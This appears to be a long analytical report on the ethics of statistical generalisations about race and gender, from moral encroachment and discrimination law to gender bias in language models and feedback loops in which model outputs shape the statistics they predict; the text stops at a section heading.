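Gendler concludes that people who reject racial inequality but live in a society structured by race must either fail to absorb facts about groups, and so reason badly, or absorb them and then spend effort suppressing the associations that come with them. In one experiment she describes, white participants did worse on a test of mental control after a polite conversation with a Black experimenter than after one with a white experimenter. Refusing to use the facts can also harm reasoning. In studies by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, most participants accepted higher insurance premiums for riskier neighbourhoods when race wasn't mentioned, but rejected them when the description linked risk to a neighbourhood's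 racial make-up. Gendler infers that a society structured by race seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) replies that people can know a stereotype without activating it, and can arrange their surroundings so that nothing triggers it. *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* also denies that the dilemma is tragic, and adds that people need to know about stereotypes to recognise when one wrongs somebody. These replies reduce the mental burden of knowing the figures, but they do not settle what the woman in the lobby should conclude from 91 per cent.

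### Raising the standard of evidence

Defenders of moral encroachment say that she should not have concluded that Franklin was staff. They hold that the amount of evidence a person needs before believing something depends partly on what is morally at stake. Basu starts from a simple condition. Believing a claim p on evidence E is justified only if

P(p given E) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold. The evidence determines the left-hand side but not t. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts, that is enough for a diner who merely dislikes nuts, but not for one with a deadly allergy. Basu argues that a history of injustice also raises t. The club's figures are accurate, but they are products of racism, and people who rely on such figures owe more care to those they judge.

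The view is radical because the extra demand does not come only from the risk of a mistake. Basu imagines Nathaniel, a visitor who likes to estimate how well staffed clubs are. He silently counts every Black person he sees at the club as a member of staff, then leaves. Basu thinks he wrongs both Franklin and the real attendants, even though he is right about the attendants. Basu's *A Tale of Two Doctrines* separates this claim, that a belief can itself wrong someone, from the claim that morality raises the standard of evidence.

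Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it, because we care what other people believe about us as well as how they treat us. In *Radical Moral Encroachment* she gives the example of a man who tells you that he believes women are bad drivers, but promises that he would never treat a woman differently because of it. The belief is still insulting. But the man has announced his belief, which is an act, so the example is weaker support for the claim that Nathaniel, who tells nobody, wrongs the people he counts.

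In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger reaches a similar verdict on the woman without relying on that claim. She distinguishes assigning a probability to a claim from accepting it, which means no longer considering the possibility that it is false. Everyone has to accept some uncertain things, such as that the shop has not burned down since yesterday. Bolinger allows this when the remaining doubt doesn't affect what it is best to do, or when the evidence is strong in some way other than making the claim highly probable.

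The club's figures show how the doubt can matter. Let b be the benefit of getting the coat a little sooner and c the harm of ordering a guest to fetch it. Waiting for someone in uniform has a value of about zero, and handing the ticket to the man in the lobby has an expected value of

(10/11)b − (1/11)c.

If the woman were certain that he was staff, handing him the ticket would be best. At a probability of 10/11, it is best only if the harm c is less than ten times the benefit b. Saving a minute is worth little, so even a fairly small harm makes waiting the better choice. She is therefore not justified in treating it as certain that he is staff.

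Bolinger argues that even one such mistake matters because it adds to a pattern. People like Franklin face it repeatedly, since race is visible, lasts for life and is often used to guess someone's status. Together, the mistakes deprive people of chances to show authority and to advance. Someone who knows about this pattern has a stronger reason not to add to it. In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, Basu recalls Barack Obama's remark that every Black professional man of his age had been mistaken for a valet when leaving a restaurant.

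Bolinger's account permits the same inference when a mistake would do little harm. If all staff at the club wear nameplates, a guest may walk towards Franklin to order a drink, since the guest will notice the missing nameplate before speaking. And if Franklin had worn a staff uniform to a Halloween party, he could hardly complain when someone took him for staff. He would have chosen the uniform, which everyone understands to mean "staff", whereas he did not choose his race.

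Critics can say that the woman's fault was purely practical, since she could have believed that Franklin was staff and still had the manners to check. Bolinger answers that accepting a claim already changes how a person behaves, because they stop looking for evidence against it. On her view, the woman went wrong before she held out the ticket, by accepting too soon that Franklin was staff.

Sarah Moss extends moral encroachment to some beliefs that something is only probable. In an example adapted from Moss, a consultant visits a firm where almost every female employee is an administrative assistant, and sees a woman in the corridor. Moss thinks we have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may differ from a typical member of their group, and that a consultant who neglects this duty is at fault even for believing that the woman is *probably* an assistant. One objection is that "probably"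 already allows for exceptions. Defenders of the duty answer that people can admit exceptions in principle and still pigeonhole the person they are looking at.

### Keeping the ordinary standard

Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, defends the traditional view that only considerations bearing on truth can justify a belief. One objection to moral encroachment concerns eye colour. Most people in the world have brown eyes, so it is reasonable to believe that a person chosen at random probably does. Brown-eyed people are overrepresented in prison, so the same belief about a random prisoner has even better support. But imprisonment is morally significant and may raise the stakes, so moral encroachment could forbid the belief about the prisoner while permitting the less well-supported belief about the person chosen at random.

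Gardiner also imagines a teacher who believes that half of the class will do better than average but forms no belief about the other half. The teacher may be kind but is not reasoning well. Refusing to apply statistics to individuals can also hide injustice. If Ali is a professor whose parents did not go to college, her career is impressive partly because she, as an individual, was less likely to have it. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* describes an opposite puzzle, in which high moral stakes seem to make belief in some racial generalisations easier to justify.

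Defenders can reply that any view on which stakes matter has some odd results. The diner with the allergy also needs more evidence than a companion does for the same claim about the same dish. That reply works less well for the prisoners, because in that case one person holds both beliefs at once and can see that one is better supported than the other.

Gardiner explains the mistake at the Cosmos Club without any special moral standard. The woman had other evidence and ignored it. Franklin was eighty, unusually old for an attendant. He was hosting friends and would have behaved like a host. He was also not in uniform, and he later wrote that all the attendants were. Even a looser rule about uniforms would have changed the odds. Take Basu's figures, on which the odds that a Black man is staff are 10 to 1, and suppose that 95 per cent of attendants wear a uniform and no guest does. For a man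 without a uniform, the odds become

10 × 0.05 = 0.5, or 1 to 2.

The probability that he is staff falls from 91 to 33 per cent. The woman used an accurate figure for the wrong group. She needed the share of staff among Black men *in ordinary evening dress*. Gardiner thinks real cases are usually like this, because people treat race and gender as more informative than they are. *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgments via base rate intrusion* supports this view. It describes tasks designed so that accuracy and fairness required the same answer, and, as its title indicates, the resulting judgements were neither accurate nor fair.

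In Basu's imaginary club everyone wears evening dress, which rules out this explanation. For such cases, Gardiner distinguishes between believing something outright and believing that it is likely. If 95 per cent of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, you should believe that the dead bird was probably yellow, not that it was yellow. Likewise, the figures could at most support the belief that the man is probably staff, and the woman should be ready to drop even that belief at the first contrary sign. Two young men in a café once asked Gardiner about her homework, and she told them she was writing a book chapter. She thinks their initial guess did not wrong her, but their reluctance to give it up may have.

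Munton (2019) argues in *Beyond accuracy* that even an accurate belief about a group can be flawed. In Gardiner's summary, people can know a statistic but misunderstand which population it describes and what would change it. For instance, someone may know that most nurses are women and think this shows what women are naturally suited to, rather than which careers have been open to them. They will then expect the figure to hold in times and places where it doesn't. People can make the same mistake about the heights of trees, but it may explain why true statistics about people often cause unease. Emerick and Hildebrand, in *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds*, examine the same kind of inference in policy arguments, where people project past statistics into the future.

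Nathaniel is a hard case for this diagnosis. He may know exactly why the club's attendants are Black, and he may expect the pattern to end when the discrimination does. Basu would still say that he wrongs the people he counts. Munton discusses beliefs about groups and does not try to settle when one may apply them to individuals, so this does not answer Basu's charge. Someone who accepts both Munton's and Gardiner's explanations would have to say that Nathaniel has done nothing wrong, provided he treats his guesses as guesses.

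### Disrespect, insult and the need to generalise

Other philosophers think the wrong lies in how one person treats another, not in the standard of evidence. Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong when it is disrespectful, which includes failing to treat someone as an individual. He asks people to give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped their life through their own choices. The surgeon at the party spent years in training, which a guest could have learned from her badge or a brief conversation. A guest who ignores such evidence treats her choices as if they did not matter.

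The strength of Eidelson's account is that it allows people to generalise, but critics may think it allows too much. Under it, a guest who looks for individual evidence, finds none and then guesses "nurse" has shown the surgeon respect, but she may be the tenth woman surgeon that week to receive the same polite guess. Eidelson can reply that disrespect is only one possible wrong, and that the burden of repeated mistakes is a harm people can object to separately.

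Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans someone, as Yun, Wagner and Heilinger explain in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination* (2024). An act demeans someone if it expresses that they have lower worth and comes from a person with enough social power to lower their standing. Neither good intentions nor accurate statistics excuse it. This explains why ordering Franklin to fetch a coat seems worse than mistaking a tall stranger for a basketball player. Both guesses rely on averages, but only the order to Franklin repeats a long history of treating Black people as servants.

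Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds the rival view that discrimination is wrong when it makes people worse off. On that view, an insult that harms nobody is hard to count as a serious wrong. People also often disagree about what an act means. In the nurse example, the complaint that it demeans a surgeon to be taken for a nurse seems to assume that nurses deserve less respect. A defender of Hellman can answer that meaning depends on how a society actually ranks people. The surgeon can respect nurses fully and still object to the assumption that a woman in a hospital must hold the post with less authority.

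The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that we could stop generalising about individuals. A minimum drinking age applies to every seventeen-year-old, including those who would drink responsibly. Courts trust eyewitnesses because people in similar conditions usually see correctly, so even "individual" evidence depends on a generalisation. If treating people according to the average of a group were always wrong, much of the law would be wrong too. In *Racial Profiling*, Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser apply a qualified defence of this kind to a much harder case. They argue that under certain conditions the police use of race is neither unfair nor a violation of rights, but they reject any unqualified answer for or against.

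The best reply to Schauer is that two rules with similar error rates can distribute their errors very differently. Bolinger considers a town where the Blue Bus Company owns 90 per cent of the buses. A bus injures someone, and nobody sees its colour. If courts went by market share, they would hold Blue Bus liable for every such accident, including those the other company caused. An eyewitness who is right 80 per cent of the time is less reliable, but the witness's mistakes do not all fall on one company. Similarly, a drinking age burdens everyone for the same few years, while generalisations about race or sex usually burden the same people for life.

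Schauer accepts part of this. Because race and sex are so noticeable, people give them more weight than the evidence warrants. A rule against using them, even when they are somewhat informative, may therefore improve decisions overall. This argument defends the rule as a practical safeguard and does not depend on the claim that each accurate generalisation wrongs somebody.

### Pensions and insurance premiums

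The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required female employees to pay 14.84 per cent more into its pension fund than men on the same wage, because women live longer on average and so draw their pensions for longer. Nobody seriously disputed the statistics, but in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that requiring the higher contributions violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

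Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, accepted that the generalisation was true. But the Act forbids an employer to discriminate against any *individual* because of sex, and many women die younger than the average man. Those women took home less pay throughout their careers and got nothing in return. Stevens added that life expectancy may also differ between races, and that the Act plainly would not let an employer pay people less for belonging to a longer-lived race.

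Chief Justice Warren Burger disagreed. No employer can know how long a particular worker will live, so a pension fund has to rely on group averages, and insurers had used separate mortality tables for men and women for more than a century. He thought equal contributions favoured women at men's expense.

A simplified example shows the size of the subsidy. Suppose men draw a pension of $10,000 a year for 20 years on average and women for 23. Ignoring interest, each man's pension costs $200,000 and each woman's $230,000, which is 15 per cent more. With the Department's mix of employees, the average cost is

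(10,000 × 200,000 + 2,000 × 230,000) / 12,000 = $205,000.

If everyone pays the average, men pay 2.5 per cent more than their group costs and women about 11 per cent less. In a workforce that was half female, men would pay 7.5 per cent more. Stevens replied that insurance always makes better risks pay for worse ones. Healthy workers help pay for the care of sick ones, and only habit makes that subsidy seem fairer than one between men and women. He also found no exception in the Act for employers who could show that equal treatment cost more. The ruling still allowed an employer to give each retiree an equal sum to buy a pension on the open market, where insurers were free to take sex into account.

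The European Union's top court reached a similar result for private insurance in the *Test-Achats* case (2011), on narrower grounds. A 2004 directive required equal premiums for men and women, but let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged that exception. The court did not question the statistics. It reasoned that the directive treated men and women as in comparable situations, so an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's aim and conflicted with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The exception ended on 21 December 2012.

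The Council of the European Union had doubted that men and women are comparable when their risks differ. The court relied on the directive's premise that they are comparable and said little to defend it. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the court, offered a fuller moral argument. She thought insurers often used sex as a convenient substitute for habits that are harder to measure, and that nobody would accept premiums based on skin colour, even if it was linked to a risk such as skin cancer.

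Equal premiums can push up prices more easily in a voluntary market than they did in Los Angeles, where employees had to join the pension plan. Suppose young men's car insurance claims average €1,500 a year and young women's €900. With equal numbers of each, a single price has to be €1,200 to cover claims. If half of the women find this too expensive and give up their cars, the average claim rises to €1,300, and insurers have to raise the price to match. They can limit this effect by using other information. After the ruling, the European Commission advised that insurers could still charge more for powerful engines, even though men on average drive more powerful cars. This answers some of the moral complaint, because drivers can choose a smaller engine but cannot choose their sex. It also restores part of the price difference between men and women.

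Lenders face a similar choice when the college an applicant attended predicts repayment but also correlates with race. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) ask how much accuracy a lender should give up to avoid using such a factor, and how much extra interest it would be fair to charge everyone as a result. They argue that some disparity for some group is often unavoidable, and that developers should make these trade-offs deliberately.

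### A probability, a pronoun and a decision

It is unclear whether a language model believes anything, so the claim that a belief alone can wrong someone is of little help in deciding what a model should produce. Arguments about errors, decisions and public meaning are easier to apply to models because they don't depend on what happens inside the system.

Suppose a model correctly reports that a nurse has an 80 per cent chance of being a woman. Bolinger's argument gives no reason to change the number, because the moral considerations she raises matter only when somebody decides whether to ignore the other 20 per cent. Her position is compatible with Corbett-Davies and Goel's advice to courts to keep the risk estimate accurate and put value judgements into the decision threshold. On Moss's stricter view, the estimate itself may be objectionable, at least as a judgement about a particular person.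 But even that would be a reason to withhold the 0.80 rather than replace it with 0.50, which would be a false claim about how likely the same nurse is to be a woman.

A pronoun for a real person is different, because it discards the remaining doubt. Imagine that a system translates Turkish sentences about 100 real nurses, 80 women and 20 men, with nothing to indicate which is which. On average, its rule for choosing pronouns distributes the mistakes as follows:

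| Rule | Women called "he" | Men called "she" | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "she" | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| "She" eight times in ten | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| "She" half the time | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both versions, or "they" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always writing "she" is the most accurate single guess, but it is wrong about every male nurse. Only a coin toss gives each nurse the same chance of a correct pronoun, and it makes two and a half times as many mistakes. The concern about patterns of error counts against always writing "she", though a wrong pronoun in a translation does not necessarily damage a man's standing the way repeated mistakes about status damaged Franklin's. If the user can correct the pronoun before anyone else reads it, the case is like that of the bored guest who will see the nameplate in time.

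Nobody is misjudged when the nurse is invented, so most of the arguments about respect and evidence no longer apply. Hellman's argument still might, because a depiction can demean a group. Yun and colleagues apply it to stories that GPT-3 wrote from opening sentences taken from modern fiction. Lucy and Bamman had earlier found that the stories linked female characters with family, emotions and body parts, and male characters with politics, war, sports and crime. Yun and colleagues argue that these associations give women a lower status, and that widely used models have enough influence for this to count as wrongful discrimination, whatever its consequences.

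The argument is plausible for a pattern across thousands of stories that portray men as powerful and women as attractive. It is weaker against a skew in occupations alone, since a story about a competent female nurse doesn't present anyone as inferior. Yun and colleagues do not say how large a skew must be before it demeans, so a developer cannot use their argument to decide whether eight female nurses in every ten is too many.

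Nearly all of the objections apply together when the decision is about a real person, such as whether to hire an applicant. The employer could read the applicant's record, a mistake would do serious harm, and the law may forbid using the generalisation even if it is true. Widespread use of one model makes the errors worse because the same person can be wrongly rejected everywhere. Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers, each of which has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten rely on the same model and it gives them the same answer, the chance is 30 per cent.

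## Whether a model's outputs change the facts it predicts

The share of nurses who are women, which this report has so far treated as a fixed fact, may itself be affected by what models output. Some people who read a model's output are choosing a career, hiring staff or writing text that later models will learn from. If the output influences those choices, it helps make the model's prediction true, so the prediction's accuracy no longer shows that the model only describes the world.

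A model's outputs could change readers' beliefs about who does a job, and so about which jobs suit them. Employers may follow a model's estimate when they hire, which could change who bothers to train. A model's text could also have an effect by entering the training corpus of the next model. Each route involves a different kind of evidence, and an effect through one does not imply an effect through the others.

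### Employers who turn out to be right

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows how two equally able groups can end up unequally qualified because employers expect one to be less qualified. In the paper's model, workers decide whether to train, which is harder for some people than for others. Employers can't see who has trained, so they rely on an imperfect test result, which they interpret using their beliefs about the worker's group.

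The following example uses their reasoning. Among trained workers, 30 per cent pass the test clearly and 70 per cent get an unclear result. Among untrained workers, 60 per cent fail clearly and 40 per cent get an unclear result. Employers hire anyone who is more likely than not to have trained. Workers' training costs are spread evenly from zero to the full value of the job, and the spread is the same for men and women.

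Suppose employers believe that 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women have trained. Out of 100 men, they expect 42 trained and 16 untrained men to get an unclear result. A man with an unclear result then has a 42/58, or 72 per cent, chance of having trained, so employers hire him. Out of 100 women, they expect 21 trained and 28 untrained women to get an unclear result. The chance for a woman with an unclear result is then 21/49, or 43 per cent, so employers turn her down.

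Training raises a man's chance of getting the job from 40 to 100 per cent, so men train if it costs them less than 60 per cent of the job's value, which is true of 60 per cent of them. It raises a woman's chance only from zero to 30 per cent, so 30 per cent of women train. Both beliefs are therefore correct, and nobody has a reason to behave differently.

A model that learned from these employers' records would estimate 60 and 30 per cent. Those estimates would be calibrated, and more data would not change them. Yet if employers thought that more than 36 per cent of women had trained, they would hire women with unclear results, and 60 per cent of women would then train. If a developer introduced an estimate of 40 per cent for women, it would be above the true rate of 30 per cent at first, but below the new rate of 60 per cent once women had responded.

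Coate and Loury prove that affirmative action can lead employers to see equally able groups, correctly, as unequally productive. In the example, employers hire 76 per cent of men. Suppose a law requires the same rate for women, and women are few enough that employers comply by hiring more women rather than fewer men. At first they can reach 76 per cent only by hiring some women who clearly failed the test, which reduces the reward for training. The process can settle with 40 per cent of women trained, because trained women are then always hired and untrained women are hired 60 per cent of the time, which makes training worthwhile for exactly 40 per cent.

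Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, call this outcome patronising and contrast it with a benign one in which the stereotype disappears. The theory allows both. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created statistical discrimination among volunteers who played firms and workers, then paid the firms a subsidy for hiring from the disadvantaged group. The subsidies practically eliminated the discrimination, and their size and duration made little difference.

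A model can take part in such a loop only if employers act on its output. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. To find out what that review achieves, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 Americans screen résumés for 16 occupations. Each time, participants picked three of five male candidates. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic with equally good résumés, and the fifth was unqualified. The software's recommendations were simulated, which let the researchers set their bias. For high-status jobs, the results were:

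| How often the software favoured white candidates | How often participants picked more white candidates |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 74% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |
| 26% | 25% |
| 0% | 9% |

Participants followed the software about equally closely in both directions. Some who called the recommendations poor still shifted their choices. The participants were online volunteers with four minutes per decision and no real vacancy to fill, so professional recruiters may behave differently. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared methods on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched the CVs themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than automatic matching did. More deliberation made the lists even fairer. Perhaps people resist a skew better when they start from their own search than from a recommendation. Neither study observed the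 other half of the loop, which is whether workers then trained more or less.

### Stable without being best

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, gives a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it helps to produce:

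PR(θ) = E[loss of θ on data from D(θ)].

A model is performatively *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively *stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one that looks optimal when judged only on the data it produces.

The difference shows up in an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues. A model predicts that a share q of next year's entrants to an occupation will be women. The prediction influences applicants, and the actual share is

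w = 0.65 + 0.25(q − 0.5).

Training minimises the average squared error, which is w(1 − w) + (q − w)².

| Predicted share of women | Resulting share of women | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 0.250 |
| 65% | 68.75% | 0.216 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |

If a developer's model first predicts that women will get 65 per cent of places, they get 68.75 per cent. After the developer retrains the model on that figure, women get about 69.7 per cent, and with further retraining the figure approaches 70. A prediction of 70 per cent comes true every year. The developer could then fairly call the model accurate, but it is accurate partly because applicants have seen its prediction.

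Predicting 80 per cent gives the lowest error. That prediction is wrong, but it makes the workforce more uneven and therefore easier to predict. "Best" in this theory means the lowest loss, and someone who wanted equal shares would rank the four rows in the opposite order. Stability does not guarantee a low loss either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that search for stable models find the model with the highest performative risk.

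*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that predictions can also make themselves less likely to come true. A forecast that few men will enter nursing might discourage men from entering it, or it might prompt a hospital to recruit them. The theory doesn't specify the direction or size of the effect, so experiments have to measure them.

### What pictures and chatbots do to beliefs

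Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked American crowd workers what percentage of people in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, the same people saw eight pictures from an image search for the occupation, with a mix of men and women that the researchers had chosen, and answered again. The fitted equation was

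new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the pictures.

Someone who first estimated 50 per cent would on average say about 48 per cent after seeing eight pictures of men and 55 per cent after seeing eight pictures of women. Replacing pictures that are 90 per cent female with an equal mix would lower the estimate by only 2.8 points. The participants' first estimates tracked labour statistics well, which may be why eight pictures changed them little.

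Kay and colleagues also found that people rated search results more highly when the pictures matched the stereotype of the occupation. A search engine trained on such ratings would tend to keep showing stereotypical pictures, much as a chat model keeps using the familiar pronoun when its raters slightly prefer it.

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, chose jobs that most people know nothing about, such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). They showed 130 Americans sets of pictures that were either 90 or 50 per cent male, then asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job. Participants answered "a woman" 31 per cent of the time after the mostly male sets and 58 per cent after the balanced ones. They then chose between a male and a female applicant, and the balanced sets raised the chance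 of choosing the woman by about 24 percentage points. In a second experiment, with 137 people, pictures that were 70 per cent female led participants to expect women to be hired. In a third, with 128 people, such pictures led participants to choose women themselves.

These effects look far larger than the one Kay and colleagues measured, but the questions were different. Participants had to name a man or a woman, and a small change in belief can reverse a forced choice, just as a small change in score can reverse a classifier's answer near its cut-off. The jobs' unfamiliarity probably mattered too. If so, a model's output may influence children more than adults, and beliefs about new occupations more than beliefs about nursing.

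*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) recruited a representative sample of 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished the experiment. One group looked up 22 occupations using Google's image search, another looked them up using its news search, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women, from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible. The image group's ratings were 0.06 higher than those of either other group, while the news group's ratings did not detectably differ from the control group's.

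One explanation is that a picture of a doctor nearly always shows a man or a woman, while a sentence can leave the doctor's gender out. The text that participants found was much less gendered than the pictures. A chat model's story about a nurse called Sarah is more like the pictures because it indicates gender, so the null result for news text may not apply to it. Guilbeault and colleagues also tested participants' automatic associations. The picture group still differed from the control group three days later, but the researchers consider this part of the evidence only suggestive.

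In the closest experiment on chatbots, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (*Contaminated Collaboration*, 2026) asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some had help from a Llama model told to consider only the graduate's experience and skills, and some had help from the same model told to suggest stereotypical careers. The researchers counted an occupation as stereotypical if more than 60 per cent of its American workers shared the graduate's gender.

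| Help | Students | Plans with a stereotypical occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 45% |
| Neutral instructions | 41 | 39% |
| Stereotypical instructions | 42 | 71% |

Most of the difference was in the plans for female graduates. With the stereotypical model, 70 per cent of these plans recommended a mostly female occupation, compared with 15 per cent with the neutral model. None of the students reported noticing anything unusual about the suggestions. The difference between having no help and having help from the neutral model was too small to distinguish from chance.

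The researchers told the model to stereotype, so the experiment shows that students will take up a chatbot's bias but doesn't measure how much bias an ordinary chatbot would pass on. The students were also planning somebody else's career. None of these experiments followed people long enough to see which courses they applied for or which jobs they took. A trial could do so by giving some schools a model whose outputs match the workforce's gender shares and others a model that aims at equal shares, then comparing the pupils' applications. Until someone runs such a trial, the claim that a model's stereotypes keep men out of nursing is plausible, but its last step, from taking up a bias to choosing a career, is untested.

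### When models learn from text that models wrote

Feedback through training data does not depend on anyone's career. Suppose people use "she" for 70 per cent of the workers in some occupation, and a model learns this exactly. From then on, people write half of each new training corpus and the latest model writes the other half. People's habits stay the same. If sₜ is the share of "she" in one corpus and g(sₜ) is the share in the text of a model trained on it, the next corpus has

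sₜ₊₁ = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × g(sₜ).

If the model samples faithfully, g(s) = s and the share stays at 0.70. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and then rescales them, so g(s) = s²/(s² + (1 − s)²). The first model then writes "she" 84.5 per cent of the time, and the share in the next corpus rises to 0.77.

| How each model writes | First new corpus | Second | Third | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
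| Faithful sampling | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 77% | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Always the likelier pronoun | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Equal shares | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Matching the data therefore preserves a skew, while sharpening increases it. In the second row, the models eventually write "she" about 96 per cent of the time, though people's own rate has never exceeded 70 per cent. Each of those models still fits its own corpus perfectly, so only a comparison with what people write would reveal the change.

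The share of human text also matters. If models write four-fifths of each corpus at the same temperature, the result depends on the starting share of "she". A corpus that starts above about 43 per cent approaches 94 per cent, and one that starts below that approaches 17 per cent. People write "she" 70 per cent of the time in both cases, so the same human habits can lead to opposite stereotypes, as equal abilities led to different rates of training among the workers in Coate and Loury's model.

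In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied this kind of feedback in image classification, the labelling of people's roles in pictures, and text generation. The growth of a bias depended closely on whether the model's outputs behaved like samples from its training distribution, and models whose outputs did were more stable. Taori and Hashimoto used this finding to design a correction for unstable systems.

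*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on synthetic text generated from *Bias in Bios*, the collection of online biographies that included the surgeons. Gaps between demographic groups widened well before the models showed the usual signs of deterioration from training on synthetic text. The gaps widened most when models trained on their own output, and they widened even while perplexity was improving. The pronoun example suggests one way this could happen. When the share of "she" in a corpus rises from 70 to 83 per cent, the pronoun becomes easier to predict and the lowest achievable loss on it falls from 0.611 to 0.456 nats, so a developer who watched only the loss would think the model was improving.

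Real corpora differ from the example in several ways. Developers filter their data, and many models contribute text, not one. The direction can vary too, since recent chat models write about women in most occupations, and their text could weaken the association between men and some jobs. People also edit what models suggest. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people write short stories on a phone, most of them with word suggestions from a model that the researchers had steered towards or away from stereotypes. For each female detective, the stories had this many male ones:

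| Suggestions | Male detectives per female detective |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| Always male | 10.3 |
| Always female | 1.4 |

The increase with male suggestions was not statistically significant. Female suggestions made a clear difference but still left men in the majority. Women were 26.3 per cent of American detectives in 2023. Baumler and Daumé estimate by interpolation that a model suggesting women at that rate would lead to stories in which only 17.7 per cent of detectives were women, and that it would have to suggest women 52.2 per cent of the time for the stories to match the workforce.

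### The charge of social engineering

Outputs that have been corrected for bias can influence people too. Participants in the résumé experiment followed recommendations against the usual racial hierarchy about as closely as recommendations that reinforced it, and pictures of female perukers raised female applicants' chances. A developer who adds male nurses to stories so that more boys will consider nursing is trying to change people's lives without asking them. Critics call this social engineering, and the charge is harder to dismiss because the students noticed nothing unusual in a biased chatbot. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that firms whose predictions strongly influence people can steer populations towards whatever is most profitable for the firms.

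Supporters of correction reply that an uncorrected model also steers people. In the example of the self-fulfilling forecast, a developer raised the share of women from 65 to 70 per cent just by retraining on accurate figures. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that feedback loops from biased models can cause widespread harm without decision-makers' knowledge or consent, so the lack of consent is also an objection to leaving a bias in place.

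The reply shows that doing nothing is not automatically neutral, but influence that works by giving people false beliefs is still harder to defend. Kay and colleagues' participants began with fairly accurate estimates, so showing equal numbers of men and women in a very uneven occupation would tend to make those estimates worse. A defender of the equal pictures could answer that the exact percentage matters less to a boy thinking about nursing than knowing that men do the job. But he could learn that from a few male nurses in the results, without the numbers being equal.

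Some outputs leave people where they already were. In the corpus example, faithful sampling keeps the share at the 70 per cent that people write. Someone who objects to all steering can consistently ask for faithful sampling, but must then also object to low sampling temperatures, which raise the share to 83 per cent without anyone having chosen that. A supporter of equal shares would also oppose that rise. Kay and colleagues declined to say whether search results should exaggerate stereotypes, match the workforce or show equal numbers. In the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), Sean Munson said that designers might reach different conclusions, but that he would feel better if they knew the consequences and were "making conscious choices around them".

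## Who sets the target

A developer who leaves a model at its training optimum has still chosen a target distribution, the one in the training text. Developers make most such choices today because they select the data, the rewards and the default sampling settings. Users, legislatures, and the people whom the outputs depict or are used to judge also have a claim to make these choices.

The case for letting developers set the target is mainly practical. They can count the nurses in a million stories, far more than any one user sees, and they can change the model quickly. People who dislike the result can try a competitor. But this leaves a few companies choosing for everybody, as Rudolph and colleagues feared, and the market may not reward a fair choice. People who rated image search results for Kay and colleagues preferred those that matched the stereotype.

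Users know what they want an output for. A novelist and a publisher of children's books can each ask for a different share of female nurses without the developer's approval. But most users never state a preference, so someone has to set the default. A recruiter who sets the target for a hiring tool also decides for the applicants, who have no say.

Those applicants suffer from the tool's mistakes and may notice harms that its developer missed. But giving them the decision is hard because a group rarely has one opinion or an agreed spokesperson. For example, two male nurses may disagree about whether stories about nurses should include more men or show how rare male nurses are.

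A legislature can set rules for every company at once, and voters can replace its members. But it can also impose the majority's view of a disputed subject, and rules about which outputs count as accurate give a government power over what people read.

### Serving the operator or serving society

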